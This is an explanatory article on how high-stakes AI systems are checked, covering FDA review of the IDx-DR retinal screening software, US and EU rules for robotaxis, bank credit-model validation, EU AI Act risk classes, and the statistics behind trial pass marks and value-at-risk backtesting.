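# How high-stakes AI is audited in healthcare, autonomous driving and finance

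## Background: what a check on an AI system consists of

Auditing of high-stakes AI is the examination, before and after deployment, of AI systems whose errors can injure people or cost them money. Medical regulators examine software that makes diagnoses, road safety authorities oversee self-driving vehicles, and banks and insurers test the models they use to decide whom to accept and what to charge. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, financial services and life sciences lead this work, and automated vehicles are also well advanced, because these sectors already had safety testing and compliance regimes to build on. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public which existing regimes could serve as precedents for AI. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* (2024) lists financial auditing and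 the regulation of drugs and medical devices among the answers.

### The five parts of a check

A check on an AI system, in any of these sectors, has five parts:

1. a claim about the system, such as "this software detects eye disease in people with diabetes";
2. evidence for the claim, usually test results and documents;
3. a reviewer, who asks whether the evidence is good enough to support the claim;
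4. a decision to accept or reject the claim;
5. a consequence if the claim fails, at the time or years later.

Most of this scheme comes from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that products meet stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts with an object and the requirements that apply to it. Testing, inspection or an audit supplies evidence, someone makes a decision based on it, and a formal statement called an attestation states the result. Surveillance then keeps the attestation valid over time. The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), adds a separate review between the evidence and the decision. The reviewer considers whether the tests were suitable and adequate, a separate question from whether the product passed them.

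The fifth part comes from a different source, Goodman's (2024) *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the NTIA. The report describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences through liability, regulation or the market. If a bad result has no consequences, the evaluation may inform people but does not hold anyone accountable.

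Each part can go wrong while the others are sound. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested against a standard that covers only its electrical cord. The laboratory may do faultless work and still miss a dangerous heating element, because the claim it tested was too narrow. Medical software has the same weakness if its maker tests it only on sharp images and clinic staff then use it on blurred ones.

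A claim can also concern either performance or design. In another of Carnahan and Phelps's examples, a performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test for it, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because these leave room for new designs. Performance standards also suit software that has learned its behaviour from data, because no engineer wrote out its decision rules and a reviewer often learns more from its results than from its construction. The pass mark sets how good the results must be. It consists of a measure, a threshold and a decision rule, which someone fixes before seeing the results.

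### Audit, certification, authorisation and monitoring

The common names for checks differ mainly in who fills the roles of reviewer and decider, and in what the decision does.

An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. ISO/IEC add that the criteria must exist before the audit begins. The definition that Carnahan and Phelps quoted in 2018 called an audit "systematic, independent, documented"; the 2020 edition dropped those words and defined independence separately. A company can therefore audit itself, and an audit by a consultant it hires and controls still counts as its own. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) keeps independence in its definition but also recognises internal audits, whose results rarely reach outsiders. An audit, whether internal or external, covers the evidence and the review.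 Someone with authority must act on the finding before anything is permitted or forbidden.

Assurance is broader than auditing and includes all the evidence and checking meant to justify confidence in a system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats it as a way to show that AI systems are trustworthy. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting. They use "audit" to mean a search for faults in a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. Assurance also examines the process that produced the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement, with audits as one large element. Their point about timing doesn't fit medicine well, because auditors can inspect a device maker's quality system before the product goes on sale. But audits are part of assurance in all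 three sectors.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. When the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. US vehicle law calls this self-certification. The manufacturer declares, with legal effect, that its product meets the rules, and no one approves the product beforehand. The manufacturer therefore fills the first four roles, leaving the fifth to the state.

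Pre-market authorisation is permission from a public regulator, which statute requires before a product may be sold. ISO/IEC group regulators that protect consumers with parties who have a user's interest in the product, and note that no term exists for an attestation by such a party. Europe has two similar arrangements. Type approval is official approval of a vehicle design before sale. For medical devices, the EU relies on notified bodies, which are private organisations that member states designate to assess products. Most makers of diagnostic software cannot sell without a notified body's certificate, so certification there has the same effect as authorisation.

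Post-market monitoring means tracking how a product performs and what harm it does once it is in use. This provides new evidence for reassessing the claim. The body that issued a certificate can then suspend or withdraw it, and a regulator or maker can start a recall, which is a correction or removal of a product already in use. For software, a recall is often an update.

### Software that reads retinal images

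Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018). IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, is software that screens for it. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes with a retinal camera and upload the images to a server, and the software returns a result within minutes. No specialist has to review the result, so a family doctor's practice can offer the test (Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018).

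The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including software. On April 11, 2018, it permitted the sale of IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system it had authorized that works without a clinician's interpretation. The claim being checked appears in the device's indications for use, the legal statement of what it is for. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* gives this as the automatic detection of "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy. The company supplied a clinical study as evidence, and FDA staff reviewed it before the agency made its decision. The decision also created a legal category, retinal diagnostic software, which the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, places in Class II with "special controls". These are requirements specific to one type of device, so later makers of similar software must meet them too.

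In the EU, a notified body would make the corresponding decision. Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, check technical documentation and risk management and carry out tests. Under the separate rules for medical devices, they examine the maker's files and quality system. The United Kingdom has its own device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

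### A robotaxi

A robotaxi is a taxi with an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as one city and certain weather. Cameras, radar and usually laser sensors monitor the road, and the software predicts what other road users will do and steers, brakes and accelerates. Driver assistance can look similar from outside the car, but a person must supervise it at all times.

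In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal body responsible for vehicle safety. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set a minimum "threshold of performance" for vehicles and equipment (NHTSA, 2020). Manufacturers certify that their own products comply, and the law requires them to take "reasonable care" in doing so (NHTSA, *New Manufacturers Handbook*, 2026). NHTSA does not approve vehicles, but it has run a compliance testing programme since 1968 to check them after certification, and manufacturers who break the rules face civil penalties.

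The handbook's list of equipment under the standards includes tyres, brake hoses, child seats and motorcycle helmets, but not driving software. A robotaxi maker can therefore certify its lamps and seat belts without certifying how well the car drives. The law on defects still covers the software, because any system or component of a vehicle counts as equipment. If NHTSA or the maker finds a safety-related defect in equipment, the maker must notify owners and provide a remedy, whether or not a standard covers the part.

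State agencies fill some of the gap, because states license drivers and regulate the use of roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission issues permits for carrying passengers in them. European countries instead have type-approval authorities, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority and the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, which approve a vehicle's design before it is sold.

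### A credit-scoring model

A credit-scoring model uses data such as past payments and current debts to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default. The bank sets a cut-off and either refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above it or charges them more. Insurers use similar models to set premiums.

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation are the three federal agencies that supervise US banks. They expect banks to check their own credit-scoring models and do not authorise individual models for use. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance on how banks should do these checks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) centres on model validation, a critical review of whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. Validation generally comes before first use, though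 a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier under tighter limits. The guidance also calls for effective challenge, meaning criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

In the five-part scheme, one institution makes the claim, gathers the evidence, reviews it and decides, with different staff in different roles. The consequence is the weakest part on paper. The Federal Reserve's text and the accompanying OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), both state that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act where poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers conventional machine-learning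 credit scores.

State insurance departments supervise insurers in the United States, which has no comparable federal supervisor for insurance. In many lines of business, insurers must file their rates with these departments. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how they treat customers. In EU countries, national and European supervisors share responsibility for supervision.

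### Why different harms lead to different checks

When the retinal software misses a case, the harm falls on one patient and develops slowly. A false all-clear looks the same as a true one, so the patient may notice nothing until their sight is already failing. The clinic is also unlikely to catch the mistake, because no specialist looks at the result. Researchers can best count such errors before the software is sold, when they can compare its answers with those of experts on the same patients. This is a good reason to require the evidence early and to let an outside body decide whether the software can be sold.

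A crash is immediate and public, and it can injure pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part. Serious crashes are also rare per mile driven, so a test programme of practical size may record few or none. Evidence from actual operation therefore matters more than it does in medicine, as do permits that limit where a fleet can drive and powers to take cars off the road quickly. Carnahan and Phelps consider a maker's own declaration suitable where the consequences of failure are low, penalties are adequate, "and/or" a mechanism exists to remove bad products from the market. Cars don't meet the first condition, so the American system relies on penalties and recalls.

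A credit model can harm the bank or the applicant. If it underestimates defaults, the bank loses money, so the bank has a motive to find the error and supervisors can leave much of the checking to it. Supervisors still step in because a failing bank also hurts depositors and other banks. An unfair refusal harms the applicant, and the bank may never notice because it does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The applicant cannot see the model or compare the decision with other people's, and the unfairness often shows only in statistics across groups.

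The Federal Reserve's guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which fits losses to the bank much better than harm to loan applicants. A validator could therefore approve a profitable model that treats one group unfairly. Applicants rely mainly on other laws for protection. In the United States, the chief one is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

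Harm does not explain everything. The same car can cause the same crash in Munich and in Phoenix, yet German law requires approval of the design in advance and American law accepts the maker's word. Legal tradition accounts for much of that difference, and it decides who holds the power to say no:

| System | Who decides | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal software, US | FDA | Before sale | Binding; no sale without authorisation |
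| Retinal software, EU | Notified body | Before sale | Binding; no sale without a certificate |
| Robotaxi, US federal rules | Manufacturer | Before sale | Legal duty to certify; NHTSA can seek penalties and recalls |
| Robotaxi, US state rules | State agency | Before driverless service begins | Binding where the state requires a permit |
| Robotaxi, EU and UK | Type-approval authority | Before sale | Binding |
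| Credit model, US: soundness | The bank itself | Usually before first use | Unenforceable guidance; supervisors can act on unsafe practice |
| Credit model, US: fairness | Agencies and courts | Mostly after the lending decision | Binding law against discrimination |
| Insurance pricing model, US | State insurance department | When the insurer files rates, or later | Varies by state and line of insurance |

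## Finding out which checks apply to a system

A regulator can act only on systems that its rules cover, so the first step is to classify the system. Medical device law and the EU AI Act classify software mainly by its intended use, the purpose its maker states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under road law, classification depends on whether a person or the system is driving. Under the US bank guidance, it depends on the technique behind the software and the size of the bank. The maker or user usually has to classify the system first, and a regulator may disagree later.

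### Medicine: is the software a device, and how risky is it?

In US law a medical device is a product intended for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, and software can qualify on its own. In 2016 Congress excluded five kinds of software from the definition. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists them: administrative support for health facilities, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, patient records, the transfer and display of data, and some clinical decision support (software that helps people choose a diagnosis or treatment). The last exclusion matters most for AI.

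FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued and then corrected in January, explains the four criteria. Software must meet all of them to stay outside the definition:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
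3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, retinal screening software and almost anything else that reads scans is a device. Software that analyses a stream of measurements, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor, is also a device because the readings form a pattern. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information rather than a pattern.

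Under the third criterion, software can offer a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one, but software that gives a specific directive is a device. FDA makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The product is still legally a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements, which it calls "enforcement discretion". This exception applies to a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the tool predicts an event within 24 hours.

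Urgency also counts against software under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to examine the reasoning. FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Inadequate disclosure counts against software as much as urgency does. One of the agency's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It counts as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables behind each recommendation. A maker could therefore move such a product out of regulation by publishing more about it, without changing the software.

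Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third criterion and is a device, although other FDA policies may spare it from enforcement. One of these policies covers low-risk "general wellness" products, and FDA's reading of it has recently changed. In July 2025 FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. According to the National Law Review, the agency cited the company's marketing, including a claim of "medical grade" insights. At the time, FDA held that estimating blood pressure was inherently medical because of its link to hypertension. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that the agency reversed its position the following January and accepted that such wearables can be wellness products. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness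 Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the sensor must be non-invasive, the output must serve only wellness, and the product must not pose a safety risk or substitute for an authorised device.

Once software counts as a device, its maker has to establish its risk class. Class I is low risk, Class II moderate and Class III high, and the class largely determines what the FDA requires before sale. Most AI devices so far have fallen into Class II.

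The rules are less clear for hospitals that build their own tools. FDA's four criteria concern what software does and for whom, regardless of who wrote it, and the agency lists a sepsis alarm as a device. Yet a hospital using such an alarm on its own wards is not selling anything. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he thinks neither commercial device rules nor having no rules suits them. EU device law already has an exemption for health institutions that make devices for their own patients, on conditions such as not transferring the device to another institution.

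### Driving: who has to watch the road?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the main legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is driver assistance that can steer and control speed at the same time, and automated driving systems begin at Level 3. A Level 3 system may still need the person to take over, while Level 4 and 5 systems must bring the car to a safe state by themselves.

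The boundary between driver assistance and automated driving matters because it changes who is responsible. With driver assistance, the human must by law catch the system's mistakes, so regulators can treat that person as the safeguard. An automated driving system has no such safeguard, so its maker or operator has to show that the software can drive. California therefore requires special permits for automated vehicles but not for cars with driver assistance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised system is in control. In the EU, both kinds of system need type approval, under different technical rules.

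A manufacturer has considerable control over whether its product counts as driver assistance or as autonomous driving. Tesla has sold Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer and brake through city traffic, as driver assistance. "Supervised" means that the driver must watch the road, which keeps the feature outside California's permit system, but the label doesn't ensure that drivers actually watch. Two cars with similar cameras and software can therefore face very different checks because only one maker promises that its car needs no supervision.

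### Finance: is it a model, and is the bank large enough?

The Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. It covers a formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default, for example, but not a rule that rejects applicants under 18.

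A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores applicants but not a language model that reads their bank statements, although the language model's outputs vary more and are harder to test. Banks are still expected to use their own risk management to determine controls for tools outside the guidance, but the footnote provides no method for this. In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

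Many systems combine a language model with a conventional model. For example, a language model might extract an applicant's income from payslips and pass the figure to a conventional scoring model. The guidance still covers the scoring model and treats input quality as one source of a model's risk, so a validator has good reason to examine the extraction step too.

The guidance is also limited by bank size, but it may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if its models are numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The guidance does not cover insurers. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

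### The EU AI Act's categories and dates

The AI Act adds a second classification to the EU's sector laws. Systems it classifies as "high-risk" must meet requirements for matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first is that the system is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product requires third-party assessment. The second is that the system's use appears on a list of sensitive uses.

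Diagnostic software usually falls under the product route, because it is itself a medical device and most such software needs assessment by a notified body. Credit scoring cannot fall under that route, because the European Commission does not count purely financial loss as a danger to health, safety or property. It is instead on the list of uses, which covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or lending to companies.

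A system on the list can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The maker must document that judgement and register the system. A system is never exempt if it does profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics, such as their financial situation.

Most of the *EU AI Act* does not apply directly to vehicles. Article 109 instead requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain vehicle safety rules, so which of those requirements a car must meet depends on what the rules contain.

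The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products.

| System | Route into the high-risk category | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
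| Life and health insurance pricing for individuals | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Motor and home insurance pricing | None | No high-risk duties |
| Medical software that needs a notified body | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of vehicles | Regulated product, under vehicle law | No direct duties; vehicle rules must take them into account |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model, so a supplier that sells a credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged to others in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Medical device makers may also be excused from some of the Act's duties, because the European Union has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where sector law already protects people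 equally well.

### One language model, three uses

Suppose three companies build products on the same language model. The first makes a phone app that asks people about their symptoms and suggests likely causes. In the United States the app is a medical device, because it advises patients. Its maker would have no precedent to follow. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that use generative AI.

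The maker could avoid this in several ways. It could sell the software to doctors as a tool that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, which closely matches one of FDA's examples of software it would not regulate. The fourth criterion would then be the main obstacle, since a company building on someone else's language model may not know enough about the training data to describe it. Or the maker could drop diagnosis and offer wellness tips. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that does this in 2024 and said the feature did not require a submission to FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Anyone can also type the same symptoms into a commercial chatbot, which FDA does not currently oversee, and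 get much the same answer.

In the EU, an app that suggests diagnoses is a medical device and will generally need assessment by a notified body, so the high-risk duties will apply to it from August 2028. Disclaimers help less there, at least under the European Commission's draft guidelines. If a maker presents a general system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

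The second company puts the model in a car, where it finds restaurants and changes the music. The model doesn't drive, so neither the driver-assistance rules nor those for automated driving apply, though US defect law still covers it as vehicle equipment. Under the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, whatever its maker intended. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances, where AI that saves fuel is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that only schedules the heating is not. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to argue that a car assistant that can switch off the headlights at night is only a convenience, although vehicle law would still set most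 of its requirements. If the assistant can also overtake on a spoken command, it becomes part of a driving system, and the duties depend on whether the driver has to watch the road.

The third product summarises loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. The US bank guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover this product, however the supplier describes it. A supplier could take a scoring product out of scope by replacing a conventional model with a generative one, although fair-lending law would still apply. In the EU, the product is on the list of high-risk uses because it assesses creditworthiness. Calling it a "document summariser" might support a claim that its task is only preparatory, but the claim fails if the summary evaluates the applicant's finances in a way that amounts to profiling.

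The bank may also take on the maker's duties. If it buys a general office assistant and starts using it to assess applicants, it changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then give the bank documentation and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly specified that no one was to turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the bank must still demonstrate compliance, even though it may be unable to examine how the model works.

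## Fixing the pass mark before the test

Many rules leave open how well a system must perform, so someone has to choose the pass mark. When they choose it matters as much as how high they set it, because a developer who has already seen the results can usually find a measure, a group of patients or a cut-off that makes the results look adequate.

### Six choices that decide the result

A pass mark for a diagnostic system depends on the measure, the threshold, the population, the reference standard, the sample size and the decision rule. If the maker chooses any of these after seeing the results, a weak system can pass.

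Studies of screening tests usually report two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when most people tested do not have the disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) analysed the results of 819 people screened with the retinal software IDx-DR, of whom 621 did not have the disease. A program that answered "no disease" every time would have been right for 76% of them but missed everyone who had the disease.

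The threshold is the minimum acceptable value of the measure. Screening software also has an internal cut-off, the strength of evidence at which it reports disease. Lowering this cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a maker free to adjust it can meet a threshold for either measure alone. A sound plan therefore sets a minimum for both and freezes the software before the test.

The choice of patients and the reference standard, the method for deciding who has the disease, can change a result by ten percentage points or more. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in ordinary clinics, but an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap to a stricter reference standard in the clinics, better photographs used to apply that standard, and less selective recruitment of patients.

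A system can score well on a small sample by luck. If ten patients with a disease are tested, a system with a true sensitivity of 70% has about a 1 in 35 chance of detecting it in all ten, which would give an observed sensitivity of 100%.

The decision rule defines what counts as a pass. It specifies whether just the measured value must exceed the threshold or the whole range of plausible values must, and how to count patients whose images the software could not read. It also has to limit the number of attempts, because a bad system with a 2.5% chance of passing one analysis has a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten independent analyses.

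### How IDx-DR passed

IDx, the company that developed the software, paid for a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care clinics between January and July 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the first set of images after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took a second, better set of the same patients. Three experts at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the second set by majority vote, and their grades were the reference standard.

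A contractor locked the company's software before the trial so that the company could not change it, and held the images and results in escrow until the data were final. The expert readers and the statisticians could not see the software's answers, and nobody analysed the results partway through.

Midway, a statistician activated a planned switch towards recruiting people with high blood sugar, because more of them would have the disease. This made the healthy group less typical of ordinary patients, so the plan prescribed a correction to specificity, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. Because the method was already in the plan, the adjustment is less suspicious than one the company thought of afterwards.

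The software found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease. Using the prescribed statistical method, Abràmoff and colleagues estimated its sensitivity at 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) of 81.8% to 91.2%. They report pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Specificity is clearly above its mark because its whole interval, 88.3% to 92.7%, is higher. The interval for sensitivity extends more than three points below its mark, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

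The statistical plan did not require it to. For each measure, the plan contained two numbers:

| | Value the trial had to rule out | Value the planners designed the trial around | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The 75% figure is the null hypothesis, which the data had to make implausible. The 85% figure is the alternative hypothesis, a level of performance at which the planners wanted the trial to have a good chance of success. For the software to pass, the results had to rule out both null values, each with at most a 2.5% risk of a false pass. This meant that the lower end of each 95% interval had to be above the null value. For sensitivity, the lower end was 81.8%, well above 75%.

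The gap between the two numbers also determines how many patients a trial needs. The planners calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease to give a system with a true sensitivity of 85% at least an 85% chance of passing. If they had raised the floor from 75% to 80% and kept everything else the same, the standard formula would have required about 530. Roughly a quarter of the people analysed had the disease, even after the targeted recruitment, so the whole trial would have been much larger and more expensive.

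Because the floor was 75%, a system could pass with a result below 85%. Finding about 161 of the 198 diseased patients, or 81%, would have been enough. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of passing on this measure. If the plan had required the whole interval to lie above 85%, the software would have needed to find about 178 patients, five more than it did.

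Official descriptions make this hard to see. Abràmoff and colleagues label 85% a "superiority endpoint" in their results. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), describes 85% and 82.5% as "performance thresholds" that reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. A reader who saw only those labels could reasonably think the trial had proved sensitivity above 85%.

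There are still reasons to accept a floor of 75%. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of the cases defined by the same grading scale. The FDA reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings could catch a missed case, and that a false alarm leads only to an eye examination patients should have every year anyway. The software also flagged every patient whose photographs showed retinopathy beyond the mildest grade that counted as a case.

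Missing results could have undermined all this, because 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial had no usable comparison. For 40 of them, the reading centre had no complete grading. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. Both figures are below the advertised 85% but above the floor. In the other 33 cases, the software reported that the images were too poor to judge, and ten of those patients had the disease. Those ten do not count as misses, because clinics are instructed to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist.

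### The same software at 97.3% and 79.6%

IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, later adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the new version, LumineticsGo, on 626 people at eight primary care clinics. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it found, was 97.3% against one reference standard and 79.6% against the other.

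The same reading centre supplied both standards. For the stricter one, experts graded wide-field stereo photographs, which show depth, together with a scan that measures swelling in the centre of the retina. For the looser one, they graded only the handheld camera's pictures, which cover a smaller area at lower contrast. If the damage lies outside the picture, neither the software nor an expert looking at the same picture can find it, so under the looser standard the eye is graded healthy and the software's all-clear counts as correct.

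The looser standard is useful for measuring how well the software interprets the pictures it receives. But the camera and the software examine patients together, and patients need to know whether they have the disease. The stricter standard measures how well the whole system detects the disease, and Abràmoff and colleagues used it for their main result. They also point out that most AI for medical images is still tested against weaker standards. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its reference standard, and comparing two products on such figures can be misleading.

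The trial used the same minimums as in 2018, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. Against the stricter standard, the lower confidence limit for the software's sensitivity was 75.1%, so it narrowly passed. The reading centre's experts would have failed, because from the handheld pictures alone they found 67.2% of the eyes that the better images showed to be diseased, although they raised almost no false alarms.

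The result also depended on how the researchers counted. Sensitivity was 79.6% per eye but 81.5% per person. It dropped to 64.5% when they treated every diseased eye with an unreadable picture as a miss, though in practice the software refers those patients to a specialist. The software also missed 14 of the 60 eyes with disease classed as sight-threatening. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, none of the 14 needed immediate treatment.

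They also argue for accepting the lower sensitivity. A test helps only the people who take it, so they multiply sensitivity by the share of patients with access to the test and the share who get a readable result. On this measure, the handheld version finds more disease in the population than the original if at least 7% more people use it. That seems easy to achieve with a cheaper camera that many clinics already own. But the paper lists this analysis as not preregistered, and the trial did not test how many clinics would adopt the system. The analysis supports wider screening more than it supports a claim about any individual patient's result.

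### Counting a bank's bad days

Banking has a pass mark whose error rates anyone can calculate. It applies to models of market risk, the risk that a bank's trading positions lose value when prices move. Unlike credit-scoring models, these need a supervisor's approval before a bank can use them to set its regulatory capital, its own funds that absorb losses. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, call this use of a bank's own model the most innovative feature of the rules that introduced it. This use also gives banks an incentive to understate risk, because a lower estimate lets them hold less capital.

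Most of these models are ordinary statistics rather than AI. A common method applies past days' price changes to today's positions and finds the loss that only the worst 1% of those days would exceed. But the test uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it would work just as well on a neural network.

The forecast is called value-at-risk. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank should expect to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, set out the test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Over about 250 trading days, roughly a year, the bank counts the exceptions, which are the days when its loss exceeded the forecast. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now called "amber"), and ten or more in the red zone.

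A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, but chance will give some years more and others fewer. If every day has the same probability p of an exception, and the days are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k exceptions:

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01. The formula gives 8.1% for no exceptions, then 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4% for one to four. These add up to 89.2%, the chance that a correct model stays green. For a model with twice the proper exception rate, p is 0.02 and the same five terms add up to only 43.9%. The tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* give the rest:

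| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Basel Committee concluded that no single cut-off would keep both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances low. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of correct models and accept 43.9% of models that produced exceptions at twice the proper rate. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4%, but supervisors would then accept 76.4% of the models with twice the proper rate. The Committee therefore created a middle zone in which the supervisor asks for more information before deciding.

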